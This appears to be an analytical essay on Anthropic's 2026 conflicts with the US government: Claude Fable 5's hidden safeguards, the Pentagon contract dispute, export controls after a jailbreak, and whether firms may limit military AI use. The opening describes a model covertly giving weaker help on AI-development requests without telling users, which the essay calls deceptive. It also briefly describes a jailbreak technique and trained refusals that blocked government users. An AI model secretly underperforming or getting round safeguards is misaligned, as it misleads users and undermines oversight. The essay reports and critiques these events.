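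Anthropic had said in the *System Card* published with the model that the measure would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. It could rewrite the user's request, steer the model's internal activity or make small changes to its trained parameters. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", whereas users asking about biology or hacking would see that a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

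The measure was disclosed to anyone who read the relevant passage in a document of more than 300 pages, but the people it affected could not tell when it was happening. That was deceptive, whatever the motive, because a researcher might have spent weeks on a bad design without knowing that Claude had been holding back.

Anthropic reversed course within two days. Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) reported the change, and The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported an apology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says its apps now send such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason.

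The secrecy ended, but Fable 5 still declined to help with the same work. Anthropic said that helping might speed up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had the same worry about its own effect on the race, so it did not invent this reason. But its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a later section of the revised document calls the original measure "competitive use safeguards".

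The restriction is also broader than Anthropic's stated reason for it, because a filter that reacts to the subject of a request will stop careful developers as readily as careless ones. Anthropic was setting up a programme to let vetted researchers use the restricted biology abilities. A similar programme for AI developers who could show they had good safeguards would have fitted its stated worry better. Ball was right that the measure suppressed competition, but this does not show that Anthropic invented the danger for that purpose.

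### Does Anthropic's money buy silence?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic's money makes safety groups reluctant to criticise it. The sums are certainly large. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and two early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are among the largest donors to AI safety work. The stock market listing has made much of this wealth easier to give away.

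Anthropic's own gift of 5 per cent of its stock would have been worth about $88 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. According to Anthropic, the fund that holds the stock is structured so that its stake increases as the company grows. If any of that money goes to safety groups, they will have a financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Groups that are only hoping for a grant could be influenced in the same way.

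People have criticized Anthropic openly, which is evidence against any general silence. Calvin called the leaked draft infuriating within days of its publication, and lawyers, evaluators and safety writers joined in. Several hundred people signed the MisAnthropic Statement a month later. But nobody can count those who softened a report or decided not to write one, and friendship or a shared view of the problem might have the same effect as money.

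Hendrycks has interests of his own. He has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI for a token salary, and his centre has received grants from Moskovitz's philanthropy, though his case shows that such money does not always buy loyalty. A fair test of his allegation would compare how funded and unfunded groups responded to the same conduct, and check whether funded groups were harsher when OpenAI did something similar. The conflict of interest he describes is real, but until someone runs such a test, its effect on what people say remains unproven.

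### Telling belief from self-interest

There is good reason to think the warnings are sincere. Shane Legg called AI his greatest worry in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic staff say alarming things that would make poor marketing. People with no lab to protect give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a fellow pioneer of the field, told Transformer in October 2026 that people who prioritise safety should leave the leading AI companies, advice that does not promote Anthropic. Amodei can also point to his list of costly decisions.

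But sincere people can still be self-interested. Someone who believes in the danger may find it easy to believe that the best remedy is the one that suits their company. A lab's support for a policy that serves both safety and its own business, as chip controls do, is very weak evidence of its motives. How it acts when the two conflict is better evidence.

What a lab asks for when it doesn't expect the public to see can be evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave the Pentagon much the same reasons in private as in public, which counts in its favour. But its confidential draft bill was weaker than its public statements about regulation had led people to expect. Lobbying papers from OpenAI and Google would be just as informative about those companies.

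Another test is whether a lab accepts rules that would hurt it. Supporting SB 53 did Anthropic little harm. Supporting a regulator that could raise standards every year, or evaluators that Anthropic could neither choose nor pay, would be much better evidence of sincerity. Slowing down also suits the company in the lead, because it makes it harder for the others to catch up. If Anthropic fell behind OpenAI and still wanted everyone to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, that would be hard to call a commercial strategy.

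## Was it naive to resist the Pentagon?

David Sacks thinks Anthropic plays politics shrewdly, but Ben Thompson thinks it misunderstands how power works. In March 2026, days after Hegseth's announcement, Thompson argued in Stratechery that Anthropic had started a fight no government could let it win. His argument doesn't depend on whether the two restrictions were wise or whether Hegseth broke the law.

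### Thompson's argument

Thompson reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A law has force only if someone can enforce it. International law is "fake", in his word, because nobody stands above states and can make them obey.
2. Some weapons limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become as important as those weapons. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took him literally.
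4. A company that builds such a technology and insists on deciding how the armed forces use it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. No state will tolerate an independent power of that kind.
6. Anthropic must therefore accept a subservient position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

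Thompson conceded that today's models are nowhere near rivalling the US military, so his argument is about where the technology is heading. He also thought Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority by forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He expected the ban, if it stood, to devastate the company, which runs its models on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all Pentagon contractors.

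The comparison with international law is weaker than it looks. Thompson dismisses international law because nobody can enforce it against a state, but American courts enforce American law against the government, so that law is real by his own test. Even so, a determined government can do a lot of damage before a court stops it.

The nuclear comparison is also flawed. North Korea deters attack because it controls its own warheads, but Anthropic could not switch Claude off inside the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could buy a substitute. In February 2026 the company therefore had only the bargaining power of a supplier with a very good product. Thompson's worry would be much more serious if one lab had a system far ahead of all the others that only it could run.

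Thompson also wrote that one could see the standoff as ending properly, with the Pentagon removing Claude and finding another supplier. His final choice leaves out this outcome, which Amodei had offered to help with.

### Prediction or advice?

Thompson agreed with Palmer Luckey that elected leaders should control the military, but he called his own argument "much more basic and brutal". Most of it describes how he expects powerful states to behave, though by the end he was also making recommendations. He wrote that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality", and that he would rather the US government held this power than Amodei. AI surveillance also worried him, but he wanted new laws and stronger oversight to address it rather than a company's contract terms.

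Wiblin replied that Thompson had slipped from calling the government's behaviour predictable to treating it as acceptable. He is right that these are different. If a shop owner refuses to pay a protection racket, the arson that follows is predictable and still a crime. However, a friend who advises the owner to pay is not defending the racket. Naivety is a failure to foresee consequences, so Wiblin's reply defends Anthropic's right to refuse better than it defends its judgement in refusing.

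Wiblin also doubted that fear of a rival power explained the government's actions. He argued that a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry, not just the company that had done most to warn it. Offering the Pentagon looser terms did not make OpenAI and xAI any less able to amass power. He would also have expected officials to worry about careless developers and Chinese theft, propose legislation, and keep AI researchers on their side, but he saw none of this in March.

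His argument has some historical support. When Congress decided who should control nuclear technology, it passed a law that applied to everyone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material a government monopoly under a civilian commission.

Thompson could answer that a state has no need to punish companies that obey, so his theory predicts that the government would single out the one that set conditions. But a vindictive government might treat a defiant truck maker the same way, so the power of AI would then explain very little. A better test is whether the government also takes control of labs that have given it what it wanted, which it had begun to do within three months.

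### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

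Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios.

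The next day, officials tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. One official said they had spent hours on this early that day, while Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes, and would not describe the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter imposing export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

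The government cited national security, because the jailbreak might give attackers access to the model's hacking abilities. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called both uses unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and three of its own advisory opinions held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the department lacked this power.

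Anthropic obeyed but disputed the finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the response was disproportionate. Anthropic later tested the one working attack in the report on eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. The company had an interest in that result, but others with the report could repeat the test.

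Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

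On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

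### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to need special attention. They also had to design a voluntary framework to give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

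OpenAI's experience soon cast doubt on how voluntary this was. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that the administration cleared a wide release in July. It argued that a request carries a threat when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. The centre is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, also described the result as compulsory licensing.

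The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.

### What June shows about Thompson's theory

The events of June are the strongest evidence for Thompson. The government took Anthropic's best products off the market in a single day, without a court order or a new law, and Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, obeyed within hours. It then offered closer cooperation. On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, it joined five other companies in signing Trump's White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution"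 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are hardly subjugation, but the company was plainly more deferential than it had been in February.

The delay to GPT-5.6 also weakens Wiblin's reply. He had said that a government afraid of AI would act against every lab and propose legislation. By the end of June, the government had restricted two of the three leading labs. It still had not proposed legislation, and instead used an old export law and an unpublished framework, which probably gave officials more discretion than a new law would have.

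But OpenAI's experience counts against Thompson's advice. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon contract, and its next model still had to wait for approval. Anthropic would probably have faced some restriction on Mythos even if it had agreed to everything Hegseth wanted.

The government did treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. It made Anthropic withdraw a model that the public was already using, whereas OpenAI only had to delay a launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic because of the earlier designation. A source quoted by The Decoder thought the escalation might have had less to do with the risk than with Anthropic's relationship with the government. There are more innocent explanations. An administration official told Axios that no other model had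 passed the bar Mythos set, and OpenAI had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's mistake.

The charge of naivety fits June better than February. In February Hegseth had spelled out the threat before Anthropic refused. In June Anthropic was dealing with officials who already distrusted it, over a type of model it had called too dangerous for the general public. It declined to pause that model over a flaw it considered minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, a pause of a few days would have done Anthropic much less harm than nearly three weeks offline. But the source had a strong motive to blame Anthropic, and no company can withdraw a product every time an official calls without giving details.

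### How well did the prediction hold up?

By December 2026 Anthropic had kept the two restrictions and had not collapsed, and Amodei was still in charge. The main results of the refusal can be interpreted in more than one way.

| Outcome | Bearing on Thompson's prediction | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue | For: defiance was expensive | It made the estimate before a court blocked many of the measures |
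| It won in one court and lost in another | Mixed | The two designations relied on different laws |
| OpenAI and Microsoft supported it in court | Against: the government failed to isolate it | They feared the same treatment |
| Government agencies still wanted Mythos | Against: officials needed the company | Mythos was exceptionally good at finding software flaws |
| The stock market valued it at about $1.75 trillion | Against: the company thrived | Investors expected demand for AI to keep growing |

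The market value is the most striking of these, but it is weak evidence of whether refusing was wise. People bought the shares because they expected Anthropic to grow, and it might have been worth as much if it had signed. Bove also noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered a listing, so Anthropic may have been more willing to make peace because it hoped to sell shares. The value does show that the government did not destroy the company, although Thompson had presented destruction as the alternative to submission.

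The courts deserve some of the credit for that. Hegseth's ban on contractors was the measure most likely to ruin Anthropic, because it threatened the company's access to computing power, and Judge Lin blocked it within a month. Wiblin, who had recorded his reply the day before, correctly expected her to step in. He also hoped a victory would set a precedent protecting the whole industry, which has not happened. Unless the D.C. Circuit reverses itself, every AI supplier is now subject to a broad reading of the 2018 law, and that reading might never have existed if Anthropic had avoided the fight.

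The rest of the industry gave Anthropic only limited support. Former Trump official Dean Ball called the designation "attempted corporate murder", and rivals joined the court case. In June, however, Anthropic's own investor raised the alarm. Altman said nothing publicly about the export controls, and at the G7 summit that month he sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the room. Companies that objected to the designation because of the precedent it set had no similar reason to defend a competitor's product.

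Mythos's hacking abilities gave agencies a reason to keep dealing with Anthropic after the president had told them to drop it, but they also gave the government a reason to seize control of the model's release. This fits Thompson's emphasis on power better than his conclusion, because a company with something the state badly needs has some room to bargain, even if it cannot win an open conflict.

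The choice Thompson posed between subservience and destruction was wrong as guidance for Anthropic in February 2026, because the company survived with its two restrictions intact and OpenAI did not gain independence by complying. Thompson gave no date, so he could say that the real confrontation will come when AI is much more powerful, and that may well be true.

### Could Anthropic have handled it better?

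Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous killing, but it also wanted to help defend the United States, stay at the frontier, and influence how others use AI. Any alternative has to be judged against all these aims.

Anthropic could have refused more quietly. Emil Michael's memo complained about the company's hostility in the press, and on 4 March he still thought a deal was close, so less publicity might have made a compromise easier. But Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract, and silence would not have changed that. Speaking publicly also helped Anthropic in court, since its free speech claim depended on its having done so.

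The publicity may also have done some good outside Anthropic, since without it OpenAI would probably not have revised its contract to bar domestic surveillance with purchased data. So the public statement served Anthropic's aims fairly well, though Amodei's leaked attack on OpenAI's "safety theater" added hostility without protecting anyone.

Leaving earlier is a more attractive alternative. After Hegseth's order of 9 January, Anthropic had little reason to expect the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions. If it had proposed an orderly departure then, the Pentagon would have had more time to replace Claude before the war with Iran, and Hegseth would have found it harder to accuse the company of seeking a veto. But Michael's message of 4 March suggests that the negotiations were never hopeless. Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, so he might not have accepted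 its departure in January either.

Anthropic could also have refused all classified work from the start. The Pentagon would then have had no reason to fear losing Claude in the middle of an operation, and probably no reason to call the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic would have given up little revenue, since the 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. But refusing would not have prevented the export controls, which concerned the hacking abilities of models that Anthropic sold commercially, and it would have meant giving up on helping democracies defend themselves, which Amodei considers part of the company's purpose. People who reject that purpose can reasonably say that Anthropic should never have entered the Pentagon's classified systems, but for those who share it, January was probably the best time to leave.

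## Is it undemocratic for a company to limit military use of its AI?

Palmer Luckey thinks a defence company should not add its own moral rules to those of elected leaders, so he would have objected even if Anthropic had quietly stopped working with the Pentagon in January.

### Luckey's case

Luckey's argument starts from the fact that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. In a post on X, partly reproduced by Stratechery, he wrote that America's "imperfect constitutional republic is still good enough" to run the country without handing real power to billionaires and corporations.

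Luckey then argued that even simple contract terms that sound unobjectionable need interpreting. If a contract bans targeting innocent civilians, someone has to decide whether the ban protects a worker in a missile factory. He saw the same difficulty in a term allowing autonomous weapons only for defence, and asked whether it would cover defending something during an attack, or a carrier group parked off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Gizmodo quoted his conclusion that such terms are "moral minefields that lever differences of cultural tradition into massive control".

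Luckey went further in a New York Post interview, described in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). He said that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". He said he would follow the government's decisions about his own customers "in all cases". Luckey's company sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he gains if officials prefer suppliers that impose few conditions, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

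Hegseth made a cruder version of the argument that such limits are undemocratic when he complained about "veto power". He wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a narrower argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a company that wants the armed forces to depend on its product should not also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or put conditions on it, can endanger operations without meaning any harm. Thayer's argument is stronger than Luckey's because it does not require anyone to sell.

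### One rule under three arrangements

Suppose an officer wants to use an AI system to plan a strike on a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital. The company that built the system thinks the strike would target civilians, but the Pentagon's lawyers disagree.

If the company has declined to sell to the military, the officer uses another product or plans the strike without one. The refusal affects which tools the officer has, but the company has no say in how the officer uses them, and its opinion of the power station counts for no more than any other citizen's.

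If the company sells its system on condition that nobody uses it to target civilians, the officer and the lawyers interpret that condition first. If they think the strike is allowed, it goes ahead, and the company may never hear of it. If it does, it can complain, refuse to renew the contract or sue, and the usual remedy against the government is money. Standard federal contracts also require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, though agencies can agree to other rules. Luckey is right that the condition has some influence, because the lawyers may advise caution to avoid a breach, but a court ultimately decides what it means.

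If the company can switch the system off, it can act on its own interpretation before any court could intervene. It has this power even if the contract says nothing about civilians.

| Arrangement | Who interprets the rule during the operation | What the company can do about the strike |
|---|---|---|
| It declines to sell | The military | Nothing |
| It sells with contract terms | The military, with a court able to rule later | Complain, sue or refuse to renew |
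| It can switch the product off | The company | Stop the military using its product |

Only the last arrangement gives a company anything like a veto, and even then the officer could carry on without the product.

### Where Anthropic's contract fits

Anthropic sold the Pentagon access to Claude under a contract that limited its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the company's usage policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor shut Claude down. Wiblin said that Anthropic could not have ended the contract suddenly, and that the government had since accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

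Parts of the arrangement gave Anthropic a little more power than that suggests. Emil Michael described a process in which officers would call Anthropic in real time to ask for exceptions. Anthropic could not have stopped an officer who didn't call, but an officer who wanted to respect the contract would have needed its permission.

Claude can also refuse requests. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. For an officer planning a strike, a refusal would be more like an off switch than a contract term, because the officer would have nobody to argue with. But the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before approving it, so it can reject one that refuses too much.

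The appeals court also mentioned a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation that was under way. So Luckey was right to expect disputes about what such terms cover, but there is no sign that this one interrupted the operation.

### Does democracy oblige a company to sell?

Wiblin's main reply is that Luckey conflates two claims. Wiblin agrees that democracy requires voters to choose their leaders and those leaders to decide on national security, but not that it requires private citizens to supply their work for any purpose the government names, on terms the government sets. An engineer who turns down a job at Anduril, for example, is not overruling the president.

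Wiblin oversimplified when he added that it is undemocratic countries, such as China and North Korea, whose governments make offers nobody can refuse. Democracies also compel people. They conscript soldiers, and the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders. But democracies generally do this under laws that a legislature has passed, often with exemptions for conscience.

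Luckey cited President Truman's order to nationalise the railways, according to Gizmodo. When Truman seized the railways in 1950, he relied on a law from 1916. When he seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, no law authorised him to do so, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his powers. Truman was elected and thought the country's defence depended on steel, but neither gave him the authority of Congress.

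The same distinction applies to the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth ordered it in a memorandum, and Congress had passed no law requiring it. He was entitled to set the terms on which his department buys AI, but Anthropic turned down an official's offer and broke no law. Ben Thompson asked what should decide which uses are allowed, "if not laws, which are passed by an elected Congress". It's a fair question, but the laws Congress had passed also allowed Anthropic to refuse.

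Four technology trade associations extended this argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They pointed out that for more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available technology where practicable, to save time and money. These purchases traditionally use ordinary commercial terms. So when the Pentagon buys software on the seller's conditions, it is using a system that elected legislators designed.

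This shows that a supplier's terms are not inherently undemocratic. It does not show that the Pentagon must accept every term, and a ban on a kind of warfare is hardly routine. The associations also argued that no procurement law lets the Pentagon designate a company a supply chain risk because of a dispute over contract terms, but the appeals court rejected that argument in September. The associations' members sell to the government and want to keep using their own terms, so the associations were defending their members as well as Anthropic.

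According to Wiblin, the former Trump official Dean Ball called the punishment perhaps the most damaging policy move he had ever seen the US government attempt. Clearinghouse lists him among those who filed a brief supporting the company. It also lists a separate brief from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. In another brief, which the Society for the Rule of Law quoted, former national security officials argued that the government may end the contract if it prefers a different product, but that the Constitution forbids it from punishing Anthropic for its beliefs.

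The appeals judges wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Even if the judges are right, the government can choose its suppliers without having the power to ruin those it rejects. Many people who want elected leaders to control the military could therefore agree that Hegseth was free to drop Claude but wrong to threaten the rest of Anthropic's business.

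Luckey also wrote that the United States "cannot possibly accept" Anthropic's position. Within days, the Pentagon had agreed to bar intentional domestic surveillance in its deal with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all signed Pentagon contracts with restrictions on use. The Pentagon will evidently accept some conditions, even if it wants fewer.

Anthropic's account of its role is harder to defend than its right to refuse. In Compact, Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, quoted Amodei as saying that "Congress needs to act here" but "doesn't move fast". Amodei added that Anthropic could judge what its models do reliably and where the technology was "getting ahead of the law". McGlynn saw this as part of a long history of technology companies taking on the work of governments. He also cited Meta's private "Supreme Court"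 for content disputes and Anthropic's "Constitution" for Claude.

Anthropic knows more than most about Claude's reliability. It has only an opinion on whether surveillance law is adequate, but it needs no special authority to act on that opinion when deciding what to sell. It would need authority to impose the opinion on other suppliers or on the Pentagon, and it did not try to. Amodei made this distinction harder to see by calling the two uses "contrary to American values", as if he were speaking for the public, when he could have said only that Anthropic would not take part.

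### When only a few companies can supply the technology

A customer refused by one seller can usually buy from another, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. If they all refused the same use, their policy would restrict the armed forces much as a law would, although nobody had voted for it.

The more suppliers the military has, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse a particular use. If each company had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, four suppliers would all refuse only one time in sixteen, compared with half the time for a single supplier. The decisions are not actually independent, because the labs recruit from the same small group of researchers, and some OpenAI and Google employees publicly backed Anthropic's limits. A joint refusal is therefore more likely than it would be if each company decided independently.

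Replacing a supplier can also be slow. The trade associations said that contractors could not simply uninstall Claude, because they had used it to write code throughout their products and often could not tell which lines came from it. Some had found no adequate substitute for particular tasks, and in some cases a replacement would take at least six months. The associations described these difficulties to show how much harm the designation did, but the difficulties are also some of the best evidence for Thayer's warning about dependence.

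Hegseth was less worried about this when he met Amodei in February, saying that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Three days later, OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude without affecting operations. So Anthropic's refusal probably caused expense and delay, but it did not deprive the armed forces of AI.

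Drug companies have also refused to supply a lawful government use. In 2016 Pfizer barred its distributors from reselling certain drugs to prisons for lethal injections, after more than twenty other manufacturers had imposed similar limits. This made executions harder to carry out in states whose elected legislatures had chosen to keep the death penalty. Even if the companies were wrong to do this, those states kept the power to decide how to punish crimes. Some found other suppliers or changed their methods, and Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024.

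#### Google and Project Maven

Luckey brought up Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven and warned of a world in which Silicon Valley executives have "more foreign policy power than the president". Later events do not support him. Palantir took over the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that US forces used against Iran. Google's employees feared the project would lead to autonomous weapons, but keeping their company out did not stop the project. The government lost a capable supplier for a time but kept control of the programme.

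#### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX had much more direct power in Ukraine, whose army depended on its Starlink satellite internet service. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so it could guide naval drones towards Russian warships. Musk refused, later saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off the service there, then issued a correction saying it had never been on. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

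Even by Musk's account, one businessman decided whether a particular attack could go ahead as planned. Luckey and Hegseth fear this, but Musk could do it because he controlled the network during the fighting. Ukraine was also a foreign government with no authority over SpaceX. Musk later said he would have turned the service on if the US president had told him to.

In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract. Written terms can reduce a company's power, because they commit it in advance and leave less to its owner's judgement in the moment. An army that relies on a company able to shut off its service is much more exposed without such terms, although Luckey treats them as the source of the danger.

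The concern about scarce suppliers is therefore sound, but it applied only weakly to Anthropic in 2026. It would be serious if one company had a system that no rival could match, could withdraw it at will, and threatened to do so to influence military operations. Even then, the government could insist on long notice periods and on keeping a working copy of the model, fund a rival, or ask Congress for a law compelling supply.

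### What Americans told pollsters

Wiblin thought the public was on Anthropic's side, and cited a poll that YouGov ran for The Economist on 6–9 March. YouGov (2026) described the choice as between letting AI companies restrict how the military uses their tools and letting the military use the tools "any way it wants". Respondents favoured the companies by 44 per cent to 25. Democrats did so by 64 to 10, but Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24. Polls in this series sample adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel.

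The wording probably helped the companies, because the Pentagon had asked for "any lawful use", which sounds more restrained than "any way it wants". Some respondents may also have been expressing a dislike of AI. Those who expected AI to have bad effects on society supported the companies by 52 per cent to 18 per cent, while those who expected good effects leaned slightly towards the military.

Two other polls asked the question differently. The think tank ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies, published a survey taken on 25 February, two days before the designation. The survey, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of uses a company might restrict. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* offered voters a compromise between the company and the military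 as a third option.

| Poll | People surveyed | Company may set limits | Military should have access | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US adult citizens | 44% | 25% | Not offered |
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults | 53% | 29% | Not offered |
| Change Research | Voters | 42% | 17% | 23% |

Opinion favours the companies in all three polls, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording. Republican opinion is less clear. In ITIF (2026), 43 per cent of Republicans would let companies restrict such uses, but only 24 per cent took the companies' side in YouGov's poll. Naming the uses may explain the gap, or the dispute may have become more partisan after Trump attacked Anthropic.

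People agreed more about which military uses of AI are acceptable than about who should decide. In ITIF's survey, 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, as did 81 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans. Only 21 per cent favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons.

Wiblin asked whether it is "really so democratic to deny the people what they want". The polls are evidence against Hegseth's suggestion that he was defending the wishes of the American people against a company. But governments get their authority from elections and laws, and a poll of a few thousand people cannot give anyone that authority. Wiblin would presumably still defend Anthropic's right to refuse if the results were reversed, so his case does not depend on them. An outright majority sided with the companies in only one of the three polls. Respondents who sided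 with the companies may simply have wanted these uses stopped, no matter by whom, and a law would stop them more reliably than one company's contract.

### What Congress could settle

Congress has had a chance to legislate in the annual bill that authorises military spending. In June Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

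Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* noted that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. That month, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the bill, which had not become law by early December.

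The effect of such a provision would depend on its final wording. A rule that a human must bear ultimate responsibility is weaker than one that a human must choose every target, because an officer can take responsibility for a list that software drew up. The Pentagon already has a policy requiring human judgement over the use of force. Putting a rule like that into law would at least stop a future secretary from dropping it with a memorandum.

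In April 2024 the House voted to close the gap in surveillance law that worried Amodei. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei could cite this as proof that the law has not kept up. Luckey could reply that elected legislators knew about the practice and left it legal, so a company should not override them. Both readings are possible, because a bill can fail from either lack of time or opposition.

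If Congress banned both uses, the "any lawful use" clause would exclude them too, and Anthropic's two restrictions would hardly matter. Unlike Anthropic's contracts, the ban would also apply to every other supplier. It would give courts and congressional committees a rule to enforce, although secrecy would still make violations hard to find.

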